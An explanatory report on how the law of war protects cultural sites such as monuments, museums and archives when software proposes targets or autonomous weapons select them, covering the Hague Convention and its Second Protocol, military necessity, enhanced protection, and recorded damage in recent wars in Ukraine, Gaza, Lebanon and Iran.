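# Protecting cultural property when targeting is delegated to autonomous systems

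## What cultural property is and how targeting is delegated to machines

In the law of war, cultural property means the buildings, sites, objects and collections of great importance to the heritage of peoples. The main treaty on it is the 1954 Hague Convention, and a Second Protocol of 1999 added stronger rules for the states that joined it. Both require armed forces to spare such property, with narrow exceptions. People chose the targets when the Convention was written, but software now proposes some targets, and some weapons select their own once switched on. The question is whether forces that target this way can still protect cultural property as the treaties require.

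On 10 March 2026, for example, a strike hit government offices in the Iranian city of Isfahan, near Chehel Sotoun, a colonnaded pavilion with frescoes and mosaics, set in gardens. Videos showed glass and masonry fallen from the pavilion's walls, according to Michigan Public's *Iran's cultural heritage sites are being damaged by American and Israeli strikes* (2026). Israel's military said it was striking facilities of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Iran, Israel and the United States are all parties to the 1954 Convention, as the International Law Association (ILA) notes.

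The Isfahan report does not mention AI, but *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces an attack on a school in the same war to a targeting process that relied on intelligence that had not been updated after the site changed. It is therefore reasonable to imagine versions of the Isfahan case that involve AI. Suppose that software searches imagery and intercepted calls and flags the offices as a possible headquarters. Or suppose that an armed drone, set to strike anything that looks like a missile launcher, circles over the district while a launcher stands under the palace wall. In each version, somebody has to take account of the palace at some particular moment. Finding that moment requires knowing what counts as cultural property and how a force gets from a general aim to a strike.

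### What counts as cultural property

Article 1 of UNESCO's *Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property* (1954) has three parts:

- Movable or immovable property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people". The examples include monuments, archaeological sites, groups of buildings that are of interest as a whole, works of art, manuscripts, and important collections of books or archives.
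- Buildings whose "main and effective purpose" is to preserve or exhibit movable cultural property. Museums, large libraries and archive depositories belong here, and so do refuges intended to shelter such objects in wartime.
- Centres that contain a large amount of either, which the Convention calls "centres containing monuments".

Origin and ownership make no difference, nor does it matter whether a monument is religious or secular.

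A museum qualifies as cultural property through its function, so a concrete building from the 1970s qualifies if its main purpose is to house an important collection. An archaeological mound can qualify even if nothing stands on it, and a ruin can qualify just as an intact palace can. A refuge for artworks may be a tunnel or a warehouse, because the definition does not require it to look like a cultural building. An old house normally does not qualify unless it has great importance of its own or belongs to a group of buildings, such as a historic quarter, that has such importance as a whole. Failing to qualify does not make the house a lawful target, because the law of war still protects it as a civilian object. The same is true of a village church or a school library of no special importance.

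How much property the definition covers depends on the words "every people", which can be read narrowly, to include only masterpieces that matter to all humanity, or broadly, to include the heritage important to each people. O'Keefe (2009), in *The Meaning of 'Cultural Property' under the 1954 Hague Convention*, wrote of "seemingly widespread though rarely confessed confusion" on the point. *Protection of Cultural Property* (O'Keefe, Péron and colleagues, 2016), a manual for armed forces that UNESCO co-published, adopts the broad reading. Under it, property qualifies if it is of great importance to the heritage of a particular state, and the state on whose territory it lies is the first to judge whether it is, provided it judges in good faith.

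This makes the category very large and hard for an outsider to look up. The few states that have given figures each report tens of thousands of buildings and sites, plus the contents of 100 to 250 museums, galleries, libraries and archives. Almost no state tells potential enemies exactly which objects it counts as cultural property, most do not use the Convention's blue-and-white emblem at all, and a foreign planner may be unable to access a national heritage register. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore advise commanders who are in doubt to treat everything of historic, artistic or architectural significance on foreign territory as cultural property.

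This definition is hard for machines to apply. A sensor can measure a building's shape and temperature, but the building's importance to a people's heritage is a judgement that somebody has made, often without publishing it. Software can use that judgement only if a person has first put it into data.

### World Heritage sites and cultural heritage in general

News reports tend to describe damaged monuments by their World Heritage status, which is different from the 1954 Convention's definition of cultural property. The World Heritage List comes from a separate 1972 treaty and contains places of "outstanding universal value", including natural sites. In December 2016 it held 814 cultural sites worldwide, fewer than the number of protected buildings and sites that some single states report under the 1954 Convention. The List includes only places, while Article 1 of the Convention also covers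 paintings, manuscripts and archives wherever they are.

O'Keefe and colleagues treat a cultural site's place on the World Heritage List, or on a state's tentative list of future nominations, as practically conclusive evidence that it is cultural property. But not all cultural property is listed. UNOG Newsroom's *World Heritage protection during the war in the Middle East* (2026) reports that by April 2026 UNESCO had confirmed damage to five cultural properties in the war, two of them World Heritage sites and three of national importance. A targeting database built from the World Heritage List alone would have missed the three sites of national importance.

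An even smaller group of sites has enhanced protection, the stronger regime that the Second Protocol offers to heritage "of the greatest importance to humanity". An intergovernmental committee decides which sites receive it, and in December 2016 twelve sites in seven states had it. All other cultural property has general protection, which requires no registration.

"Cultural heritage" is wider than any of these. ICOMOS, the International Council on Monuments and Sites, which advises the World Heritage Committee, counts physical loss, disruption to practices and loss of access to a place as damage to heritage. A festival or a craft is heritage in this sense. The Convention, however, protects property, which has a location that a planner can put on a map.

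### From the commander's aim to the assessment after the strike

In a planned campaign, most decisions about a target come long before anyone fires. NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, arranges them in a cycle of six phases. National procedures differ in detail, but the cycle is a useful guide to where a cultural site, such as a palace a short walk from an enemy headquarters in an office block, can enter the process or drop out of it.

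The targeting cycle starts with the commander's objectives and guidance, such as disrupting the enemy's control of its missile forces. NATO's political council approves the broad groups of targets that the commander may choose from. This stage can already include guidance on what belongs on the no-strike list, the database of objects that forces may not attack because law or policy protects them.

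The office block becomes a target in the second phase, target development. Analysts treat the enemy's missile command as a system and break it down into components, then individual buildings, to see which ones the system depends on. They record each candidate's identity, location, function, significance and description. A board with operations, intelligence and legal staff then decides whether to validate the candidate. Validated targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on when or how a force may strike them. The palace goes on the no-strike list if somebody has recognised it as cultural property.

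Staff next assess capabilities by working out which weapon or other means would produce the wanted effect on the office block, what else it would damage, and how to reduce that damage. In the fourth phase the commander sets priorities, gives final approval and assigns forces, and may also cancel an engagement. Mission planning and execution follow, with orders to the air, land or naval command that will carry out the strike. In the last phase, assessment, staff work out whether the strike had the intended effect, what collateral damage it caused and whether to strike again. Their findings are used in the next round of the cycle.

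Whichever route a target has taken, the force must positively identify it before a strike. NATO's definition of positive identification covers both function and location. A target's file can give its location to the metre and still be wrong about its function, which is roughly what Chennamkulath describes in Minab.

The time available determines how much of this work staff can do on a target. Deliberate targeting deals with validated targets that the force knows to exist. Some are scheduled for a fixed time; for others, described as "on call", staff have planned the action and wait for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting deals with targets in the current period of operations, usually the current 24 hours. Staff may have begun a file on such a target but not located it in time, or they may not have expected it at all and must complete development, validation and prioritisation on the spot.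 The headquarters in the office block is a typical deliberate target, while the launcher that has just parked under the palace wall is a dynamic one, and whoever handles it may have minutes to find out what the wall belongs to. In close combat and self-defence, even this shortened procedure does not apply.

### Software that proposes and weapons that select

Machines enter the cycle at two quite different places.

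A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or checks targets, leaving the decision to people. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that armed forces could use such tools at every step of the targeting process. They can gather and sort satellite images and communications, show information on maps, identify enemy forces, and calculate the likely effects of a weapon. Much of this technology is decades old. Traditional systems follow rules that a programmer wrote and give the same output for the same input, as when a program calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often difficult to trace how they get from input to output.

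The difference matters for a site like Chehel Sotoun. A rule-based program could compare a proposed aim point with the coordinates on a no-strike list and raise a warning if they were too close. Its mistakes would come mainly from errors in the list or the coordinates. A system that has learned to recognise headquarters from traffic, antennas and calls could propose a building that appears on no list, and it could also mistake another building for a headquarters because it fits the pattern. Both kinds of software count as decision support. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because some of these systems appear to diminish the human role in the decision.

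The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. Its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement, weight or a radio signal. The weapon compares the measurement with a target profile, a generalised description of the things it is meant to strike, and strikes if they match. The profile might be the radar signature of a type of warship, or the shape and speed of a type of vehicle. The user therefore chooses a kind of object, an area and a period, but will probably not know which particular object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

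Nothing in this definition requires AI, and several weapons in service already meet it:

- Mines, the simplest case, where the profile may be no more than a certain weight.
- Sensor-fused munitions, which search the ground beneath them for vehicles and fire at what they detect.
- Some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.
- Close-in weapon systems, such as the rapid-firing guns with which ships shoot down incoming missiles, and the active protection systems that do a similar job for armoured vehicles.

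Some weapons that look autonomous do not involve delegated targeting. A missile that steers itself to a target, or locks on to one that a person has picked, is autonomous only in navigation or tracking. Decision-support systems do not involve delegated targeting either, because a person still decides on the strike.

The ICRC reports that forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also reports that forces are widening the range of targets and situations, for example with loitering munitions. This brings autonomous weapons closer to towns and their monuments. A target profile describes the object to be struck but not its surroundings, unless the designers add them. An air-defence radar in the courtyard of an old caravanserai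 therefore matches its profile just as well as one in open desert.

### Delegation as a matter of degree

Delegated targeting includes both autonomous weapons and software that proposes targets for people to approve. They differ in whether a machine or a person triggers the strike, but that difference does not reliably show how much of the thinking people still do.

Software could have played any of three roles in the targeting of the office block. A planner may have found the building without help and used software only to draw the map. Software may have ranked it among a dozen buildings that analysts had already chosen. Or software may have found it, assembled the evidence and passed it to an officer who has other proposals waiting and no separate source of information. A person approves the target in all three cases, and none of them involves an autonomous weapon. In the third, however,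 the software has in practice selected the target before the officer approves it. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe this as agency distributed between humans and machines, and see a risk that people in some situations will not think critically enough about what the software gives them.

Autonomous weapons vary just as much. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles over open sea selects its own targets, but it has few to choose from, and an operator is ready to stop it. A loitering munition that searches a city for an hour has many more possible targets. Its user can reduce that number beforehand by setting a smaller area, a shorter search or a stricter target profile, and an operator with a working link may be able to call off the strike. The palace's protection depends on which person or program had its location, and whether that person or program could still change or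 stop the attack.

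## The legal test for an attack on or near a cultural site

A force that knows where a palace stands, and can still change its plans, has to work out what the law allows. Attacks on cultural property are unlawful as a rule. The exceptions are narrow and differ between treaties, so a commander's legal adviser has to answer a series of questions:

1. Is the object cultural property?
2. Which treaties bind the attacker in this conflict?
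3. Has the object become a military objective?
4. If it has, does an exception to its protection apply?
5. Who must take the decision, and what warning must come first?

If the target is beside the site, such as a missile launcher under its wall, further rules govern the damage the strike may do to the site.

Suppose enemy soldiers have set up an observation post on the highest tower of a medieval citadel and are using a radio to direct artillery fire at troops advancing in the valley below. The last garrison left generations ago, and the state counts the citadel among its most important monuments, so it is cultural property. It is not marked with a blue shield, but protection does not depend on one. Slobodan Praljak, who commanded Bosnian Croat forces in the 1990s, argued at his trial that his forces had no duty to spare mosques and Mostar's Old Bridge because the other side had not marked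 them. The trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected the argument, as *Two Wrong Ways of Thinking about the Legal Protection of Cultural Property* recounts.

### The treaties that bind the attacker

Most of the written rules are in three treaties. Fobbe (2025), in *How to protect outstanding cultural heritage from the ravages of war*, counted 133 parties to the 1954 Convention and 82 to its Second Protocol. Additional Protocol I, which states adopted in 1977 to supplement the Geneva Conventions, has general rules on targeting in wars between states and one article on cultural heritage. Membership is uneven among the states involved in the recent wars in Ukraine and the Middle East:

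| State | 1954 Hague Convention | 1999 Second Protocol | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | No (signed, not ratified) |
| Israel | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Iran | Yes | Yes | No (signed, not ratified) |
| Lebanon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Second Protocol therefore does not govern American or Israeli attacks on Iran, Israeli attacks on Lebanon or Russian attacks on Ukraine. Under its Article 3, reprinted in Britain's *Cultural Property (Armed Conflicts) Act 2017*, a party owes the Protocol's duties only to other parties and to outside states that accept and apply its rules. So Iran does not owe them to the United States either. The Protocol does apply to any civil war on a party's territory, and O'Keefe and colleagues take its rules on attack to cover armed groups fighting that state.

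Customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states generally do and accept as law, binds states whatever they have signed, unless they have persistently objected to a rule. The ICRC's study of customary humanitarian law deals with cultural property in Rules 38 to 41:

- Under Rule 38, forces must take special care not to damage historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science, education or charity, unless these are military objectives. They may attack property of great importance to the heritage of every people only if military necessity imperatively requires it.
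- Rule 39 applies the same necessity test to any use of such property that is likely to expose it to destruction or damage.
- Rule 40 prohibits seizing, destroying or wilfully damaging monuments and cultural institutions, as well as theft, pillage and vandalism.
- Under Rule 41, an occupying power must prevent the illicit export of cultural property and return what has left illegally.

The duty of special care extends to a village church that does not meet the 1954 definition of cultural property. O'Keefe and colleagues find that customary law largely matches the Hague treaties in substance but not in every procedural detail, and those differences matter for the citadel.

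### When a monument becomes a military objective

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I limits attacks to military objectives, and the Second Protocol defines them in practically the same way. To qualify, an object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in whole or in part, must also give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

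O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a fortress, though built for war, is by nature a historic monument once an army has decommissioned it. If troops are still stationed there, any contribution to military action comes from its use. "Purpose" means intended future use, which could conceivably matter for a historic bridge, port or railway station. Location could matter if a building blocked the attacker's line of fire. In almost every realistic case, though, the attacker will have to rely on the enemy's current use of the site. In the Mostar case, the tribunal's appeals judges found in 2017 that the Old Bridge had been a military target at the time of the attack because the opposing army was using it.

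A cultural site in military use may be attacked only if it contributes to the fighting itself, as opposed to the general war effort, and attacking it would bring a concrete advantage. The post on the tower easily meets the first condition because it directs artillery. The second is less certain, because destroying the tower may gain very little if the observers have an equally good view from the neighbouring ridge or a drone already does the same job. The answer can also change within the hour, because the tower stops contributing once the observers leave. The advantage of attacking the tower does not justify attacking the chapel across the courtyard.

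Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. Under Article 7 of the Second Protocol, they must also do everything feasible to verify that it is not protected cultural property. What is feasible depends on the situation. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast a planned attack, for which there may be plenty of intelligence, with an immediate return of fire. They add that low reconnaissance flights in daylight may be feasible where the enemy has no air defences, but not where it has many. If doubt remains about whether a place of worship, a house or a school is in military use, parties must presume under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I that it is not.

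### The exception for imperative military necessity

Under Article 4 of the 1954 Convention, states must refrain from any act of hostility directed against cultural property, and from using it or its immediate surroundings in ways likely to expose it to destruction or damage. They may waive either duty "only in cases where military necessity imperatively requires such a waiver". The same article forbids theft, pillage, vandalism and reprisals, and allows no waiver for these. A state may not disregard its duties because the other side failed to safeguard the property in peacetime.

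The drafters did not define imperative military necessity, and the Convention's text gives a commander little guidance beyond the word "imperatively", which at least excludes convenience. General Eisenhower had made the same distinction in a December 1943 memorandum to commanders in Italy, quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, in which he wrote that he did not want military necessity "to cloak slackness or indifference".

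Article 53 of Additional Protocol I prohibits acts of hostility against historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that are part of the cultural or spiritual heritage of peoples. It also prohibits reprisals against them and their use in support of the military effort. It appears stricter than the 1954 Hague Convention because it mentions no waiver, but it applies "without prejudice" to that Convention, and O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the Convention's rules prevail where the two conflict. The waiver therefore remains available between Russia and Ukraine, which are parties to both treaties.

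The scope of the military necessity waiver in Article 4 of the 1954 Hague Convention is contested. O'Keefe and colleagues state as a general rule, for all states, that nobody may attack cultural property unless it has become a military objective and no feasible alternative would bring a similar advantage. Both conditions appear in the Second Protocol but not in Article 4, and O'Keefe and colleagues in effect hold that custom now requires them of everyone. A state outside the Protocol could dispute the second condition in particular, and argue that a serious military need is enough even when a slower or costlier option exists.

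This disagreement may decide the outcome for the citadel. Suppose the attacker is bound only by the 1954 Convention and custom, as the United States and Israel are. On the loose reading, the commander may strike the tower once convinced that the advance cannot continue under observed artillery fire. On the strict reading, the commander must first consider going round the hill, surrounding the citadel and waiting for the observers to surrender, using snipers or smoke, jamming radios, and striking the guns themselves. If any of these is feasible and would bring a similar advantage, then the attack on the tower is unlawful on this reading. On either reading, the Convention has no rule about the commander's rank and does not require a warning to the enemy. Additional Protocol I does require warnings, but only for attacks that may affect the civilian population, and only where circumstances permit.

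The question of necessity arises again if the attacker captures the citadel and wants to blow up the tower to stop the enemy returning to it. O'Keefe and colleagues apply the same standard when a force demolishes property it controls, and add that the force may destroy no more than necessity demands.

### What the Second Protocol adds

Article 6 of the Second Protocol keeps the 1954 waiver but specifies its conditions. A party may invoke it to attack cultural property only "when and for as long as" the property has, "by its function, been made into a military objective", and only if no feasible alternative would bring a similar advantage. The Protocol does not define "function". O'Keefe and colleagues accept that property under general protection can in law become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, but they expect use to be the only ground anyone could seriously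 put forward.

Only an officer commanding a force the size of a battalion (usually several hundred soldiers) or larger may decide to invoke necessity. The commander of a smaller force may do so only "where circumstances do not permit otherwise". The attacker must also give an effective advance warning "whenever circumstances permit".

In the citadel, a platoon leader whose soldiers are under fire should normally pass the request up to a higher headquarters. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that a higher headquarters has more information, more experience and a better view of the competing considerations. It may know that another unit will reach the enemy guns within the hour. If the observers leave after the warning, the tower is no longer a military objective and the attacker must spare it. If they stay, the warning still gives the other side time to move the museum's collection out of the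 building or protect it where it is. A small unit that has lost contact with its headquarters may use the exception to the rank requirement, but it must still satisfy itself that the tower is a military objective and that no feasible alternative exists.

The rules on rank and warning bind only states that have joined the Protocol and groups fighting those states. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend that everyone else follow the rules as good practice.

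### Enhanced protection

The 1954 Convention already had a higher tier, called special protection, but it rarely worked. A site had to lie at an "adequate distance" from large industrial centres and important military objectives, which excluded many monuments in cities, and a single objecting state could force the applicant into arbitration. Fobbe recounts that when Cambodia's government applied to register Angkor in 1972, Cuba, Egypt, Romania and Yugoslavia objected that it did not legitimately represent the country. The government abandoned the application, and no state registered another site until 2015.

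Enhanced protection under the Second Protocol has no distance rule, and movable objects can qualify. Article 10 sets three conditions: the property must be of the greatest importance for humanity, national law must give it the highest level of protection, and nobody may use it for military purposes or to shield military sites, which the party that controls it must confirm in a declaration. Other parties have sixty days to comment on a request, and if any do, the intergovernmental committee needs a four-fifths majority to approve it. Once hostilities have begun, a party can ask for provisional protection, which has no condition about national law. The committee has also been lenient about national law in an ordinary case. It listed Mali's Tomb of Askia in 2016 before the necessary laws existed, and gave the government eighteen months, later extended by two years, to adopt them.

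The enhanced protection list has grown quickly from its twelve entries in 2016 because of the wars in Ukraine and Lebanon. The committee added 34 Lebanese sites in 2024, according to ICOMOS Lebanon's *5th extraordinary meeting of the Committee*, and 19 more Ukrainian sites on 4 December 2025, according to The Gaze's *UNESCO Grants Enhanced Protection Status to 19 More Ukrainian Heritage Sites*. On 1 April 2026 it provisionally added 39 Lebanese sites, which UNESCO's Krista Pikkat told UNOG Newsroom were additional to the 34. These additions and the original twelve total 104 sites, 73 of them in Lebanon, but the full list is longer because Ukraine already had other sites on it.

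Once the citadel is listed, its architecture, position or future purpose can no longer make it a target under Article 13 of the Second Protocol. It loses enhanced protection only if the committee suspends or cancels the status, or if, and for as long as, its use has made it a military objective. The observation post is such a use. Even so, an attack must be the only feasible means of ending that use, and the attacker must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise damage to the citadel. The general rules also apply, so an alternative such as smoke is still a reason not to attack, even though it would leave the observers in place.

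Three procedural requirements also apply. The order must come from the highest operational level of command, the attacker must give an effective warning that requires the enemy to stop using the tower, and the enemy must have reasonable time to comply. The attacker may skip these steps only if immediate self-defence does not permit them. Even then, the attack must be the only feasible way to stop the enemy using the tower, and the attacker must still take all feasible precautions. The Protocol does not specify which headquarters counts as the highest operational level. O'Keefe and colleagues take it to mean the top level of military decision-making on combat operations, which must be above a battalion commander. The platoon leader in the valley would therefore have to send the request much further up, and then give the observers time to comply with the warning.

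This protection is strong between states that have both joined the Protocol, but much weaker in the wars that have prompted most of the recent listings. Beaufort Castle, a Crusader fortress in southern Lebanon, closely resembles the citadel in the example. Israeli forces captured it in May 2026, according to DW. After strikes there, ICOMOS Lebanon and UNESCO recalled in a joint statement that nobody may attack cultural property or use it for military purposes, particularly when it is under enhanced protection (quoted in ICOMOS Lebanon, 2026). But Israel has not joined the Second Protocol, so its duty to spare the castle comes from the 1954 Convention and customary law, which include the necessity exception and have no rule on who must give the order.

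### When the target is beside the site

Suppose the enemy parks a rocket launcher at the foot of the citadel's wall. The launcher is a military objective, but the wall is not. Article 4 of the 1954 Convention covers hostile acts directed against cultural property, but has no specific rule on damage to it from a strike on something else. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, such damage has historically been the greatest single threat to cultural property in war, at least since modern bombardment began.

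Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and Article 7 of the Second Protocol require the attacker to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise incidental damage to the citadel. If the expected damage would still be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", the attack may not go ahead. When an attacker can choose between several targets for a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires choosing the one that endangers civilians and civilian objects least, which might mean hitting the launcher on the road an hour later.

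The excessiveness test has no formula. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that damage to heritage should be judged by the cultural value lost as well as the physical extent, and that because much heritage is irreplaceable, only a very considerable military advantage will normally justify harming it. In 1991 Iraq parked two fighter aircraft beside the ancient ziggurat at Ur. Coalition commanders did not attack them because the aircraft, with no runway or servicing equipment nearby, were already out of action, and destroying them would have brought too little advantage to justify the risk to the temple. The decision would be much harder if the target were a launcher about to fire on a town.

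The choice of weapon can remove the dilemma. In Libya in 2011, coalition aircraft destroyed a radar that government forces had placed on top of a Roman fortification near Leptis Magna, without damaging the fortification. The case also blurs the line between attacking a site and attacking something on it. If a small munition can kill the observers and leave the citadel's tower standing, the attacker can argue that the observers were the target and that any chipped masonry was incidental damage, to which the necessity test does not apply. This argument fails if the weapon has to bring down the tower to reach them.

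An attacker must cancel or suspend the strike if it becomes apparent that the objective is protected cultural property, or that the incidental damage would be excessive. O'Keefe and colleagues infer that forces must choose weapons and methods that let them call off a strike. During the Second World War, bomber crews sent to Rome had orders to bring their bombs back if they could not see the target.

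### The defender's duties

The soldiers have probably already broken the law by using the tower as an observation post. The 1954 Convention and customary Rule 39 forbid their side to use the citadel in a way likely to draw fire on it, unless military necessity imperatively requires this. For parties to the Second Protocol, Article 6 limits this excuse to cases in which "no choice is possible" between using the property and another feasible method of obtaining a similar advantage. If the neighbouring ridge offers the same view, necessity does not excuse using the tower. The decision to invoke necessity again falls to an officer commanding at least a battalion, with the same exception for smaller forces. If the citadel has enhanced protection, Article 12 bans any use of the site or its immediate surroundings in support of military action, even in cases of military necessity.

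The prohibition also covers passive use. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of the German defensive line around the abbey of Monte Cassino. Their reading would also forbid troops from retreating behind a monument to block the enemy's view. Stationing armed guards to protect the site does not count as military use.

Under Article 8 of the Second Protocol, parties must, to the maximum extent feasible, move movable cultural property away from military objectives or protect it where it is, and avoid locating military objectives near cultural property. No fixed distance defines "near"; it depends partly on the weapons an enemy would be likely to use. A launcher at the foot of the citadel wall is too close by any standard. Even if the defender breaches Article 8, the attacker must still apply the whole test.

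### Whether the exception is a loophole

Critics object that the side that wants to attack also decides whether necessity requires it. Fobbe writes that both attackers and defenders can circumvent general protection unilaterally. Commanders decide based on their own information, often when nobody outside the force could check it, and the 1954 text does not define necessity.

O'Keefe is among those who think the law is adequate and the problem is compliance. *International Humanitarian Law and the Protection of Cultural Property* (Charlier and Mustafayev, 2022) likewise calls for attention to shift from reviewing the rules to implementing them. *Two Wrong Ways of Thinking about the Legal Protection of Cultural Property* supports this view with an episode from the Second World War. After an appeal by President Roosevelt, Britain, France and Germany declared that they would spare civilians and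 monuments or refrain from bombing non-military targets, as long as the enemy did the same. They largely kept to this with one another for about two years, until Britain bombed Lübeck and Germany retaliated against Bath. The law did not change during this time, so it cannot explain why the restraint began or ended.

That is good evidence about governments that choose to bomb historic cities, but weaker evidence about a commander who wants to obey the law and faces an observation post in a tower. For that commander, the difference between "necessary" and "no feasible alternative" may decide whether the tower is attacked. The Second Protocol has largely closed this gap for its parties. For the United States, Israel and Russia, it is closed only if customary law contains the same conditions, so the critics' complaint applies most strongly to states outside the Protocol.

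Herman proposed in 2026 to give World Heritage sites automatic immunity. At present, as Fobbe points out, World Heritage status adds no legal protection in war beyond that of the 1954 Convention. The proposal would also simplify the first step of the test, because anyone can look up a site on the public list. By July 2026 the list had 1,273 properties, including natural ones, according to Xinhua's *25 new properties added to UNESCO World Heritage List* (2026). That is many times the number known to have enhanced protection.

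But the list is a poor fit for targeting. One of the properties added in 2026, the D-Day landing beaches in Normandy, has six parts that stretch along about 80 kilometres of coast, and few armed forces would promise never to fire into an area like that whatever the enemy did there. If the immunity instead lapsed with military use, it would come close to the enhanced protection that already exists. The list would also leave out most museums, such as the National Museum of Iraq, which was never eligible on its own. Poorer states would be at a disadvantage too. Fobbe cites a 2007 review of British nominations, which found that bids took an average of 4.8 years from the start of work to inscription and cost £420,000 to £570,000.

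If listing a site gave it automatic immunity, every listing would also become a military decision. When the World Heritage Committee considered Beaufort and other Lebanese castles in July 2026, Israel's Foreign Ministry urged it to reject the nominations and called them a "weaponization of cultural heritage", DW reports. The committee listed the castles anyway, but this did not restrict what Israeli forces could lawfully do there. If it had, the opposition would probably have been stronger. The Angkor case shows that states could block a site's registration for special protection for political reasons.

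## How cultural sites have been damaged in recent wars

Wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Lebanon and Iran have damaged thousands of cultural sites since 2022. Governments and international bodies publish counts of damaged sites, but far less is publicly known about what the attackers were aiming at. Without that information, one can only guess whether better target selection would have spared a site.

### The counts and who made them

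| Where | Who counted | What the figure covers | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Ukraine's government | Heritage sites damaged or destroyed | 2,234 | December 2026 |
| Ukraine | UNESCO | Cultural sites with damage it has verified | 523 | March 2026 |
| Gaza | UNESCO | Heritage sites with damage it has verified | At least 150 | 2026 |
| Gaza | Palestinian tourism and antiquities ministry | Sites destroyed or significantly damaged, out of 316 | 226 | 2026 |
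| Gaza | UN Commission of Inquiry | Religious and cultural sites damaged | At least 75 | 2025 |
| Iran | Iran's heritage ministry | Historical monuments where its experts recorded damage | 149 | September 2026 |
| Lebanon | UNESCO | Sites with confirmed damage, all under enhanced protection | At least 3 | June 2026 |

*Втрати нашої культури внаслідок російської агресії* (2026), published on 2 December in the government newspaper Урядовий кур’єр, gives Ukraine's total next to a separate figure of 2,720 cultural institutions. Most of these are community arts centres and libraries, many of which would not meet the 1954 definition of cultural property. A museum in a protected building could be on both lists, so adding the figures would probably count some buildings twice.

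h.ua's news summary *Російська агресія зруйнувала 2185 пам'яток і пошкодила 2686 закладів культури України* (2026) describes how Ukraine's culture ministry counts damaged sites. Regional military administrations, the ministry's own institutions and other central bodies report damage. The ministry adds late reports to the total when they arrive, so a monthly increase can include damage from earlier months. Occupied areas are hard to survey. At the end of October the list had 2,185 sites, of which only 48 were completely destroyed. Damage to the rest varies widely. In November, for example, the ministry reported that a Kyiv cathedral had lost windows and parts of its cornices but was structurally sound.

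UNESCO's figure for Ukraine, which Georgia Today (2026) reports, is less than a quarter of the Ukrainian government's. A narrow definition of heritage is probably not the main reason for the gap, since UNESCO counts religious buildings, museums, monuments, libraries and archaeological sites. UNESCO verifies each case independently, and its figure is nine months older. Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said in November that Ukrainian forces had damaged or destroyed 302 heritage sites, according to *МИД* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Ведомости. Like Ukraine's total, this count comes from a party to the war, and it is unclear whether it includes sites in occupied Ukrainian territory.

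UNESCO's count of damaged cultural sites in Gaza rose from 41 in March 2024, according to Human Rights Watch, to 110 in May 2025, according to the Italian art magazine Finestre sull'Arte. Daily Sabah's *Palestinians race to rescue Gaza’s history after Israel’s offensive* gives the latest figure, at least 150, and reports that UNESCO used satellite images. Some of the rise may reflect better access, because UNESCO also made rapid checks on the ground after the ceasefire of October 2025. The UN Human Rights Council's Commission of Inquiry into violations in the Palestinian territory and Israel gave a lower number in its 2025 report on educational, religious and cultural sites. The World Bank estimated in February 2025 that 53 percent of Gaza's cultural property was damaged or destroyed.

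The Palestinian ministry's figure is much higher, at 72 percent of the sites on its list (226 of about 316), according to a brief by the Palestine Liberation Organization's Negotiations Affairs Department. *Cultural Genocide*, a report by the human rights group Al Mezan based on field visits, interviews and documents, gives the same numbers. Al Mezan counts any damage, however, while the ministry describes its 226 sites as destroyed or "significantly" damaged. The two probably share an inventory, so the match is not independent confirmation. The percentage also depends on the inventory used. EAMENA, a project on endangered archaeology, examined 524 sites by satellite for its *Remote-sensing Assessment of Heritage Sites in the Gaza Strip* and found widespread damage.

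*Iran's heritage experts race to repair damaged sites as negotiations stall* (Geranpayeh, 2026) reports the ministry's count of 149 damaged monuments in 29 Iranian cities, out of more than 34,000 on the national heritage list. UNESCO has confirmed far fewer, and its statements are hard to reconcile. AP's *Damage to historical sites in Iran raises alarm about war's impact* reports that in March UNESCO had verified damage at four places: Golestan Palace in Tehran, Chehel Sotoun and the Masjed-e Jame mosque in Isfahan, and buildings close to the prehistoric sites of the Khorramabad Valley. UN Geneva (2026) links all four to the World Heritage List, but UNESCO's April count of five damaged properties in the region included only two World Heritage sites. The official who gave that count to UNOG Newsroom also named Tehran's Sa'dabad and old Senate palaces and a synagogue.

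Famous monuments make up a small part of the recorded damage. About four fifths of the damaged Ukrainian sites were of local significance, and 205 had only recently been identified as heritage. Of the 110 Gaza sites that UNESCO had verified by May 2025, 77 were buildings of historical or artistic interest.

### Deliberate attacks

These totals do not distinguish a mosque that was bombed deliberately from one whose windows were broken by a blast two streets away. For Gaza, Human Rights Watch considers Israel's extensive use of explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated areas "evidently the primary cause" of the damage UNESCO had verified by March 2024. Such weapons have a large blast or fragmentation radius, are inaccurate, or deliver several munitions at once. This finding identifies the means of destruction but not the intended target, since an attacker can use the same bomb to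 destroy a monument on purpose or to hit a command post beside it.

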